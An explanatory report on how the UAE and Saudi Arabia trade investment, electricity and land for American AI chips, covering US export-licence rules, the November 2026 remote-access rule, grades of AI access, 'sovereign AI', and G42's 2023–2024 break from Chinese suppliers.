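# How the UAE and Saudi Arabia trade capital, energy and land for access to frontier AI

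## Background: the Gulf states, their AI companies and American chip licences

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two oil-exporting monarchies on the Persian Gulf, want companies to build and run frontier AI, the most capable AI models, on their territory. This requires American-designed chips. Since 2023 their governments have offered the United States investment, electricity, land for data centers and some distance from Chinese technology companies. In return they have asked for the chips and for partnerships with the American firms that use them. The US government is involved in every such deal, even one between two companies, because nobody may legally send an advanced AI chip to either country without US permission. The US government grants permission sale by sale or, for a few recipients in the UAE, in advance.

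### Chips, power and money

Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of data through it and correcting its internal settings after each batch. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that they spread it over thousands of processors working at once. A finished model also needs processors every time someone asks it a question. The industry calls this processing capacity compute and measures it in chips or in the electrical power the chips draw.

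Large AI data centers usually use graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The US government claims authority over these chips wherever they go because the factories in Taiwan that make them use American software and equipment.

China also makes AI chips, but in 2025 it had few to export. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, published soon after President Trump's May 2025 tour of the region, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Public reporting pointed to about 400,000 Huawei chips of two types in 2025, probably still too few to meet demand inside China. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia, was 3,000 chips. The UAE was then arranging to import the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and no other seller could have supplied chips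 on that scale when the two monarchies struck their deals. These figures are a weak guide to Chinese production in late 2026, and faster growth since then would make the Gulf less dependent on American chips.

Much of that dependence is on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 amid a scandal. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, asked analysts how his departure would affect the Gulf's plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the existing partnerships were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, but he expected them to lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace assumed that Nvidia would honour its contracts, probably with more checks on who uses the chips.

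Electricity also limits how many chips the Gulf states can use. The UAE-US AI campus, a data-center site in Abu Dhabi that the UAE announced in May 2025, has a planned size of 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts). Just Security put its eventual capacity at up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip, which is more than an average American home draws. At that ratio, the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE was negotiating to import would need another gigawatt of power every year. Newer equipment may need more. A plan that the Saudi company Humain announced with Nvidia in October 2026 pairs about 27,000 GPUs with up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts each, if the two figures describe the same machines. American companies struggle to get permits and power at home, so a government that can supply both quickly has something to offer them.

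The Gulf states can pay for AI projects from their sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds that hold much of their oil income and can commit very large sums with the approval of a few officials. Other countries with AI ambitions, such as India, Brazil and Mexico, have no comparable funds, according to an analysis in Just Security. The analysis also notes that many of the dollars the Gulf states have promised to American projects come from selling oil to China.

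### The companies and the people who run them

G42, of Abu Dhabi, is the UAE's main AI company. *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, written in autumn 2025 at AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf monarchies, put G42's staff at 20,000. G42's subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing, renting customers processing capacity over a network. G42 is also building Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt part of the Abu Dhabi campus, for OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners in the project.

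G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI and other advanced technology. Roughly, G42 receives chips and MGX invests capital, although the two share a founder and much of their leadership.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns the AI company Humain, which the kingdom launched in May 2025, shortly before Trump arrived in Riyadh. Until then, several bodies had shared the country's AI work, including the digital arm of the oil company Aramco and the Saudi Data & AI Authority. AGSI judged that the Saudi programme had until that point been more modest than the Emirati one and more focused on domestic uses, but saw hints of larger ambitions in Humain's Arabic chatbot of August 2025 and its hurried data-center plans.

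Very few people make the decisions on the Gulf side. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, Mohammed bin Zayed, chairs both G42, the company that wants the chips, and MGX, the fund that offers the money. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the Saudi prime minister, chairs both PIF and Humain. This concentration of power speeds up decisions, and Just Security lists it among the reasons democracies will struggle to copy the Gulf's offer. It also means that a promise from G42 about its Chinese suppliers is close to a promise from the state. American regulators still formally distinguish between the company and the state. When they gave UAE government agencies favoured treatment in July 2026, they excluded state-owned corporations and approved G42 and Core42 by name.

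### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. To ship a rack of servers to a data center in Riyadh, Nvidia would first check a control list, which has entries for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Whether a chip is covered depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines its operations per second with the length of the numbers it works on.

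The licence requirement also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A holds partners. Group D holds countries of concern, numbered by reason: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. AI chips need a licence if they are bound for a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, and the UAE was too until July 2026, so both came under the AI-chip rules through the missile technology group.

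A company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is Chinese, needs a licence for these chips in any country, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a branch in Dubai. After delivery, the owner may need new permission from BIS to send the chips to another country or transfer them to someone else in the same country.

If Nvidia does need a licence, its chances depend on the review policy, which can be a presumption of denial, case-by-case review or a presumption of approval. Permission usually comes with conditions. The clearest published example is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January 2026 moved some chip sales to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants to show, among other things, that an independent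 laboratory will test every shipment and that the recipient screens its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The change also matters for the Gulf's side of the exchange, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia were offering distance from China while the US government was itself reopening a narrow channel for sales there.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised the Gulf companies themselves, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that both first had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Earlier on the day of the authorisation, Humain had said that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The licence covered about a seventeenth of that number, and it permitted shipment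 without guaranteeing it.

Some recipients can skip this procedure. The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into country group A:5. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) described it as the group's first Arab member. A:5 countries do not ordinarily need licences for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and waived it for a published list of recipients. Recipients on such a list do not need a licence for each sale, but BIS can end this status. The status of G42 and Core42 is set to lapse in April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

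### The rules from 2023 to the spring of 2026

The first American restrictions on AI chips, issued in October 2022, targeted China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, extended the licence requirement to the other countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the Gulf states. The US government feared diversion, meaning that China would get chips, or the use of them, through a third country. Just Security traces American leverage in the later Gulf deals to this requirement, which the US government could offer to relax. G42 agreed to give up Chinese hardware and formed its partnership with Microsoft during the same months and the year that followed.

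In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier, which would have capped the compute they could import. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule, and the president left for the Gulf.

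BIS had only promised not to enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the agency also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List, an export blacklist, for training AI models for Chinese parties that might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no export rule.

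The Gulf states therefore escaped the ceilings in May 2025 but remained subject to the 2023 licence requirement. Ministers had announced enormous projects that still lacked licences, and AGSI found that these projects advanced more slowly than expected. BIS reportedly issued the first licences for Nvidia chips in early October 2025, for American customers operating in the UAE. G42 and Humain received theirs in November.

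In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had never completed the notices to Congress and the head of the GAO required under its policy of not enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Exporters were also unsure which older controls still applied. BIS responded with guidance on May 31, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed that chips for companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau had always needed a licence, wherever the company operated. BIS (2026) added that "bona fide" data-center operators could keep using the chips they already had. BIS did not define "bona fide", Baker McKenzie noted, so operators in places like Dubai had to judge for themselves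 whether they qualified.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these controls applied to the hardware. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in data centers abroad, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies did so in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

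The interim final rule that BIS filed on November 16, 2026, and put into force three days later, reverses much of that position. An exporter now needs a licence to send the chips to any country if it knows they will go to a data center that gives companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts the threshold to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites. If a data center cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. Computing for systems that only rank or recommend products and content is exempt if it is reported.

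The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an owner must get BIS's authorisation before starting to rent installed chips to such customers above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. It finally removes the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries under a general licence requirement at about 45.

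In the Gulf, the effect depends on the buyer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents the licence requirement for the UAE as new, but the July rule had already kept it. Legal 500 more accurately describes the November rule as preserving the UAE's treatment, with a presumption of approval for most applications and no licence requirement for the listed recipients. The rule grants Saudi Arabia nothing comparable. As a D:4 country, it still needs licences, as it did before November.

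The set of customers a data center may serve did change in both countries. According to a Legal 500 footnote, the data-center control applies even to UAE recipients that need no licence for their purchases. An operator with the 35,000 chips that G42 and Humain each won approval for in 2025 would cross the threshold by renting about one chip in fifty to Chinese customers, and fewer in practice, because a GB300 is considerably faster than an H100. The operator also has to check whom its customers are working for, since Holland & Knight notes that BIS counts computing sold to an innocent company that is training models for a Chinese one. American cloud companies with data centers in the Gulf face the same limit, because the rule has no exception for them.

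But the rule hurts some of the Gulf's competitors more. Malaysia and Singapore had been receiving these chips without licences while G42 and Humain waited for theirs. Most buyers there now need a licence, while G42 does not for now.

The rule may not last in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". One is that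 the older controls already covered a data center whose main remote user was Chinese. If so, operators could face penalties for arrangements they had thought lawful. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

Congress is pressing for tighter controls. Hancock reports that a scandal at Nvidia involving a suspected Chinese spy gave lawmakers new arguments for attaching several chip-control bills to the annual defense act. She writes that Gulf governments worry less about Nvidia itself than about the American government becoming slower to approve the next shipment.

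### Milestones

| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | AI chips for the Gulf states begin to need a licence | Rule | Crowell & Moring |
| 2024 | G42 and Mubadala found MGX | Company | AGSI |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | The UAE announces the 5-gigawatt campus | Pledge | Hancock |
| October 2025 | BIS reportedly licenses Nvidia chips for American customers in the UAE | Licence | AGSI |
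| November 19, 2025 | G42 and Humain each win approval for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalent chips | Licence | Bloomberg |
| July 10, 2026 | The UAE enters group A:5; G42 and Core42 gain standing status | Rule | Federal Register |
| October 2026 | Humain and Nvidia plan about 27,000 GPUs | Pledge | Hancock |
| November 19, 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect | Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| April 6, 2027 | The standing status of G42 and Core42 lapses unless BIS gives notice otherwise | Rule | Federal Register |

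## What counts as access: using, renting, hosting and owning

A ChatGPT account in Dubai, G42's place on a list of approved chip buyers and Humain's licence for 35,000 chips each give someone in the Gulf access to frontier AI. They differ in what the holder can do and in who can take the access away. The table sorts access into seven grades, roughly from least to most control. A state can have several at once.

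| Grade | What the holder can do | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model over the internet | Put questions to it and build products on it | The developer or the developer's government |
| Renting compute | Run or train its own models on someone else's chips | The cloud company, its government or the state where the chips stand |
| Hosting a foreign company's data center | Tax and regulate it, sell it power, bargain for a share of its capacity | The company, by leaving, or the US government, by refusing it chips |
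| Owning chips under a licence | Decide who uses the chips and for what, within the licence's conditions | BIS, for chips not yet delivered |
| Holding standing status | Receive chips without a licence for each sale | BIS, by changing its list or letting an entry expire |
| Holding a model's weights | Run, study and alter the model on any suitable machine | Nobody, for the copy already held |
| Training a frontier model | Choose its data, languages and limits, and who gets it | Nobody, for the finished model, though its successor needs new chips |

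### Using a model and renting the machines

A government can quickly end the first grade of access, using a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, Americans included. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that customers who reached the models through the large cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the licence requirement applied to the developer and not to the companies reselling its service. The department published no criteria and at first exempted no allies. International access to the more widely used of the two models returned on July 1.

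The UAE's 2025 deal included this kind of access. According to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*, a summary of the partners' announcement that May, the UAE was to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. That would make a frontier model available to the whole population without giving the state any means of keeping it running.

A customer that rents compute has more freedom, because it can load its own software, run any model whose weights it holds, or train a new one. It still depends on the cloud company's contract and on the governments that can give that company orders. The remote-access rule of November 2026 targets Chinese renters and does not stop a Saudi ministry from renting from Amazon or Core42. But if the rule holds up despite doubts about its legality, BIS will have established that it can regulate who uses a chip long after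 the chip has left the United States, and a later rule could cover other renters.

### Hosting, owning and standing status

A host gets a building, a power customer and legal authority over the site, but it does not automatically get any computing. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register approves eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence for each sale. Any of them could fill a data hall in Abu Dhabi with its own chips and sell all the capacity abroad. An Emirati start-up would have to buy time on those machines like any other customer, so hosting may be worth less to its engineers than renting.

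Owners such as G42 and Humain have more say, because they can decide, within the licence's conditions, which models run on their chips and which customers come first. BIS would struggle to retrieve chips already installed in Riyadh, but it can refuse the next order. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this equipment loses value steeply as faster chips replace it. An owner that cannot buy newer chips falls behind within a few years.

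Standing status removes the wait for each licence, but its terms vary by holder. G42 and Core42 have it only for AI chips and related computing equipment. UAE government agencies and the eight American companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that covers many other controlled goods, including the thermal cameras that data centers use for security. The chip exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, so G42 cannot use it to supply an unlisted partner. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. MGX does not have standing status, but BIS has said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund.

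Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must also reapply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The preamble does not explain what that would involve. If G42 became American, it would probably have a steadier supply of chips, and the US government would have a stronger legal claim over the UAE's main AI company.

A country that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export rules and blacklisting of the people and companies involved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule.

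### Holding weights and training models

Anyone who has a model's weights (the file of learned numbers) and enough chips can run it without asking permission, so holding weights protects a state from an order like the one Anthropic received. Developers of open-weight models publish this file for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep it to themselves.

Holland & Knight notes that the November rule, by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, also removed the export control on the most advanced closed weights, those of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer willing to place such weights in Abu Dhabi therefore faces one fewer obstacle, although the June letter to Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company within days.

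Models whose weights anyone can download are good, but they trail the best closed models. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The test covered only hacking. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary paying customer would see a smaller difference.

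The harder problem with this insurance for the Gulf states is that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, which conflicts with their offer to keep their distance from China. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, and machines to run them, because a download site may close.

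The UAE has also produced its own weights, the best known being Falcon, a family of open-weight models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. No foreign government can take Falcon away from the UAE, though the UAE cannot withhold the versions it has published. Falcon is evidence that people in Abu Dhabi can train a large model, which takes more than money, but it has not put the UAE at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all fifty top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) come from the United States or China.

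Saudi Arabia's Humain develops Arabic-language models. A Gulf developer can build such a model on rented American machines or by adapting foreign open weights, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. Knowing that a model is Emirati or Saudi therefore reveals little about which grades of access its maker has.

Training a frontier model costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The UAE could afford that, but it would find it harder to get a reliable supply of chips and enough researchers, who account for a quarter to half of development cost.

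Better methods alone halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a developer needs about an eighth as much. A rich state that keeps its chips can therefore always train a model close to the frontier of a year or two earlier. That would be enough for most office work in Arabic, but perhaps not for defending a power grid against an attacker with a newer model.

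### Location, ownership, operation and law

Reports on Gulf data centers often fail to distinguish where the chips are, who owns them, who operates them, and whose law binds the operator. The host state has authority because it may regulate what happens on its territory. The operator's home state also has a claim, because international law lets a state regulate its nationals abroad, including companies. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates, what the two governments have agreed, and which of them can enforce an order.

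Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often a computing project's operator and location fall under different governments. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, and left out companies that had only lent money or supplied hardware. Few projects publish their chip counts, so they used investment as a stand-in for compute.

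| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus run a minority of the projects but account for about half of the investment, because they run the larger projects. Among projects with a known operator, their share of investment rises to about three-quarters. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at 53 percent, but that total includes Chinese companies operating in China. Counting only Chinese companies' projects abroad, which make up 1 percent in the same figures, lowers the foreign-operated share to about 49 percent.

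They also estimate that the US government could claim authority over 76 percent of the world's compute, which combines the 54 percent on American soil with 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. I would treat this as a rough guess, since it applies a share of planned and existing investment to capacity that already exists. American dominance would also look much weaker if most of the 36 percent with unidentified operators turned out to be domestic.

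Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries in the data with both American and Chinese operators, and American companies had the larger share of investment there. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf's largest announcements.

Stargate UAE shows that the four facts don't determine one another, even in one building. The chips will be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law. According to Middle East AI News, G42 builds the site, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the site. Those roles don't settle who owns the chips. The July rule allows G42 to buy them under its standing status and lease them to OpenAI, or an American operator to own them outright.

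American companies run the machines, whoever owns them. An order to OpenAI from the US government would bind its staff in Abu Dhabi as well as in California. The UAE could contest the order and would still control the land and electricity, but it would need somebody else to run the machines. The April 2027 deadline is less of a threat here than it looks, because OpenAI and Oracle have their own approval. They could keep importing chips after G42's status lapsed, as long as G42 was neither the recipient nor an end user. Through Stargate, the UAE therefore has access as a host and a customer, plus whatever capacity the campus terms reserve for Emirati users.

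### Converting chips into megawatts

Governments and companies announce some projects in chips and others in megawatts, so comparing them requires converting between the two. Humain's 2026 order lists 14 megawatts for about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including power for the rest of the server, the network and cooling. At this rate, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, 500,000 need about 1,150, and a 5-gigawatt campus could run about 2.2 million.

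Estimates of power per chip vary. The figure of 2 kilowatts for the Abu Dhabi campus is based on an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, quoted in Combs's *UAE chip deal*. Woodward and Rogoyski give 130 to 180 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia implies about 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

| Quantity | At 1.3 kW per chip | At 2.3 kW per chip | At 3.1 kW per chip |
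|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 chips | 46 MW | 80 MW | 109 MW |
| 500,000 chips | 650 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,550 MW |
| 5 GW | 3.8 million chips | 2.2 million chips | 1.6 million chips |

The range is wide partly because some figures cover a whole site and others only the computers, and partly because chips differ. A newer chip usually draws more power and does much more work with it, so two sites with equal megawatts can have very different amounts of compute.

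Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks Colossus 2, the American site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski count some 550,000 chips there, or 1.7 kilowatts each, which falls inside the range above. The 35,000 chips in each of the 2025 licences would need about a twelfth of Colossus 2's power, and the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE wanted would need somewhat more than all of it. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which the partners expected to switch on in 2026, equal about a fifth of Colossus 2's power. The full 5-gigawatt campus, if built, would have more than five times the power of Colossus 2.

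Woodward and Rogoyski call 100,000 chips the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Each of the 2025 licences covers about a third of that, enough chips to serve many users or train a decent model, but too few to compete with the leading developers.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Governments often call projects at any of these levels of access "sovereign AI". Woodward and Rogoyski trace this loose usage to the older debate on digital sovereignty, where "sovereignty" has meant anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. In the index they cite, about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

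Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, try to make the idea precise. The two researchers, who work at the consulting company Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and score it on four things: data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), meaning fit with local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the total is

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

where the weights (w) add up to one and express a government's priorities. Spending raises each score by less and less. Compute, for instance, follows C = 1 − e^(−a·x), where x is the money spent and a is how well the country turns money into capacity. Control over models gets an extra boost from the product of D and C, so a country short of either will find it hard to achieve.

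Adding the scores hides the differences between grades. With equal weights, a government can switch its chatbot to a foreign company's model, lose 0.2 on M, gain 0.2 on N because the new chatbot speaks better Arabic, and keep the same total. The compute formula also assumes that a buyer with money can get chips, but in the summer of 2025 G42 and Humain had money and were waiting for licences.

Singh and Sengupta also model openness to foreign technology. As a country opens up, the benefits level off while the harm from exposure keeps rising at a constant rate, so the best policy for the UAE and Saudi Arabia is to stay partly open, with safeguards. The conclusion is sensible, but the assumption of a constant rate is a poor match for the events of June 2026. Anthropic's foreign customers suffered almost no harm from their exposure until the letter arrived, and then they lost the service completely.

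Storing data in a country is also easily confused with controlling it. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localization, a legal duty to store data inside the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it. A foreign company can manage data that never crosses the border. The UAE's plan for an AI-run government by 2027 relies on what they call a sovereign cloud, built with Microsoft and Core42. The data may well stay in the country, but Microsoft is subject to American law, and Core42 depends on BIS approval for new chips.

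A minister who buys "sovereign AI" may therefore not know which risk the purchase removes. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at close to $40 billion. If an American company runs its own closed models there, the US government can still order the company to switch them off. Machines to run an open-weight model for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The model would be weaker, but it would keep working after such an order.

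## Giving up Chinese hardware: G42's agreement of 2023–2024

G42 won its first licence for a large number of American chips in November 2025, but it had begun making political concessions to get them about two years earlier. It promised to take Chinese equipment out of its data centers, sell its shares in Chinese companies and let Microsoft check how it used American technology. In return it got an investor, some rented computing power and relief from a threatened penalty, but no public promise of chips.

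### G42's ties to China

*‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) reports that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom and computing equipment, had supplied G42 with servers and other data-center hardware. The US government had sanctioned Huawei over alleged ties to China's military, which Huawei denies.

G42's ties to Chinese companies went well beyond servers. In 2020 it distributed Covid tests from BGI Genomics and ran late-stage trials of a vaccine from the drugmaker Sinopharm. In 2022 it launched 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund, and hired a former head of strategic investment at the Chinese retailer JD.com to run the fund's Shanghai office. By early 2023 the fund had bought shares worth about $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok.

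American officials also distrusted G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati citizen. He had earlier led a surveillance company called Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name). According to The Wire China, Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later. Another company under Xiao stored the data of ToTok, a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. Company representatives denied that ToTok was built for spying.

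In November 2023, *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, by Mazzetti and Wong in The New York Times, reported that the CIA and other agencies had issued warnings about G42. Officials feared that American technology would pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, and that the genetic data of millions of Americans might follow. The article relied heavily on anonymous officials. It also noted that intelligence agencies struggle to tell whether a foreign company with ordinary business in China has links to the Chinese military.

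### The talks of 2023

The US government had been pressing the Emiratis about G42 for months before the article appeared. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the company with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the CIA's director each discussed it on visits to Abu Dhabi. The Americans wanted G42 to cut its Chinese ties. Mazzetti and Wong wrote that they also mentioned possible sanctions.

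The CIA also sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi that year to judge whether G42 could be trusted. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, he began by examining the company's leaders, partners and security practices, and came to tell Emirati officials what they had to change. His work reportedly eased American suspicions. If so, the CIA's greater confidence is a little less reassuring, because the officer assessing G42 had also been telling it how to meet the agency's concerns.

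Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that G42 had separately reached an understanding with BIS in 2023, under which it would reduce its presence in China or face "potentially punitive measures". The article does not specify the measures.

In December 2023, about three weeks after the US began requiring a licence to export AI chips to the UAE, Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times.

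The announcement did not satisfy Congress. On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting 13 G42 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. In his letter, which the committee released (2024), he accused Xiao of belonging to a network of companies that support the Chinese military. G42 "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government or its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). It also claimed that since 2022 it had followed a strategy of aligning fully with American partners and avoiding Chinese companies in advanced technology.

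That claim is only partly convincing. G42 began talking to Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its Chinese-built systems, but it also opened its Shanghai fund that year and was buying ByteDance shares around the turn of the year. G42 could answer that owning shares in a company is different from working with it, but a company that had already decided to leave China would have had little reason to hire investors in Shanghai.

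In February 2024, 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China" (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*). Gallagher welcomed the news.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Axios noted in *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) that Microsoft would therefore get much of its money back through G42's cloud bills.

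Microsoft described the security terms as an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft called it binding but published no text with the announcement. The New York Times reported some of the terms. G42 had to stop using Huawei telecom equipment and seek permission before sharing its technology with other governments or militaries. It could not use the technology for surveillance, and Microsoft could audit how G42 used it.

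| Party | Gave | Got |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Its Huawei equipment and Chinese shares, a board seat, audit rights, limits on surveillance and on sharing technology | $1.5 billion, use of AI computing in Microsoft's UAE data center, a sales channel for its Arabic model Jais, no penalty |
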